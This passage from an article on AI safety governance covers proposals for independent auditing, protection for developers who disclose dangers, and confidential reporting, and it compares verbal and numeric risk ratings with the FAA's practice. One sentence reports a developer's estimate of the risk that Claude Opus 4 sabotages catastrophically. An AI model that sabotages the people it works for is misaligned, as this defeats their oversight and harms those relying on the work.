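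Workshop participants wanted independent organisations to check such work, and they wanted a rule against anyone auditing a model they helped to build. The Boeing unit that approved safety documents on the FAA's behalf illustrates the conflict of interest when a company checks its own work. The participants also proposed legal protection for developers who disclose a danger before they have fixed it, and a confidential reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation.

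Developers usually state their conclusions about risk in words rather than numbers. In an October 2025 report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 as "very low, but not completely negligible". Readers could take that to mean 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The FAA's circular attaches a number to each of its verbal ratings, so an engineer who disagrees with a rating can challenge the calculation behind it.
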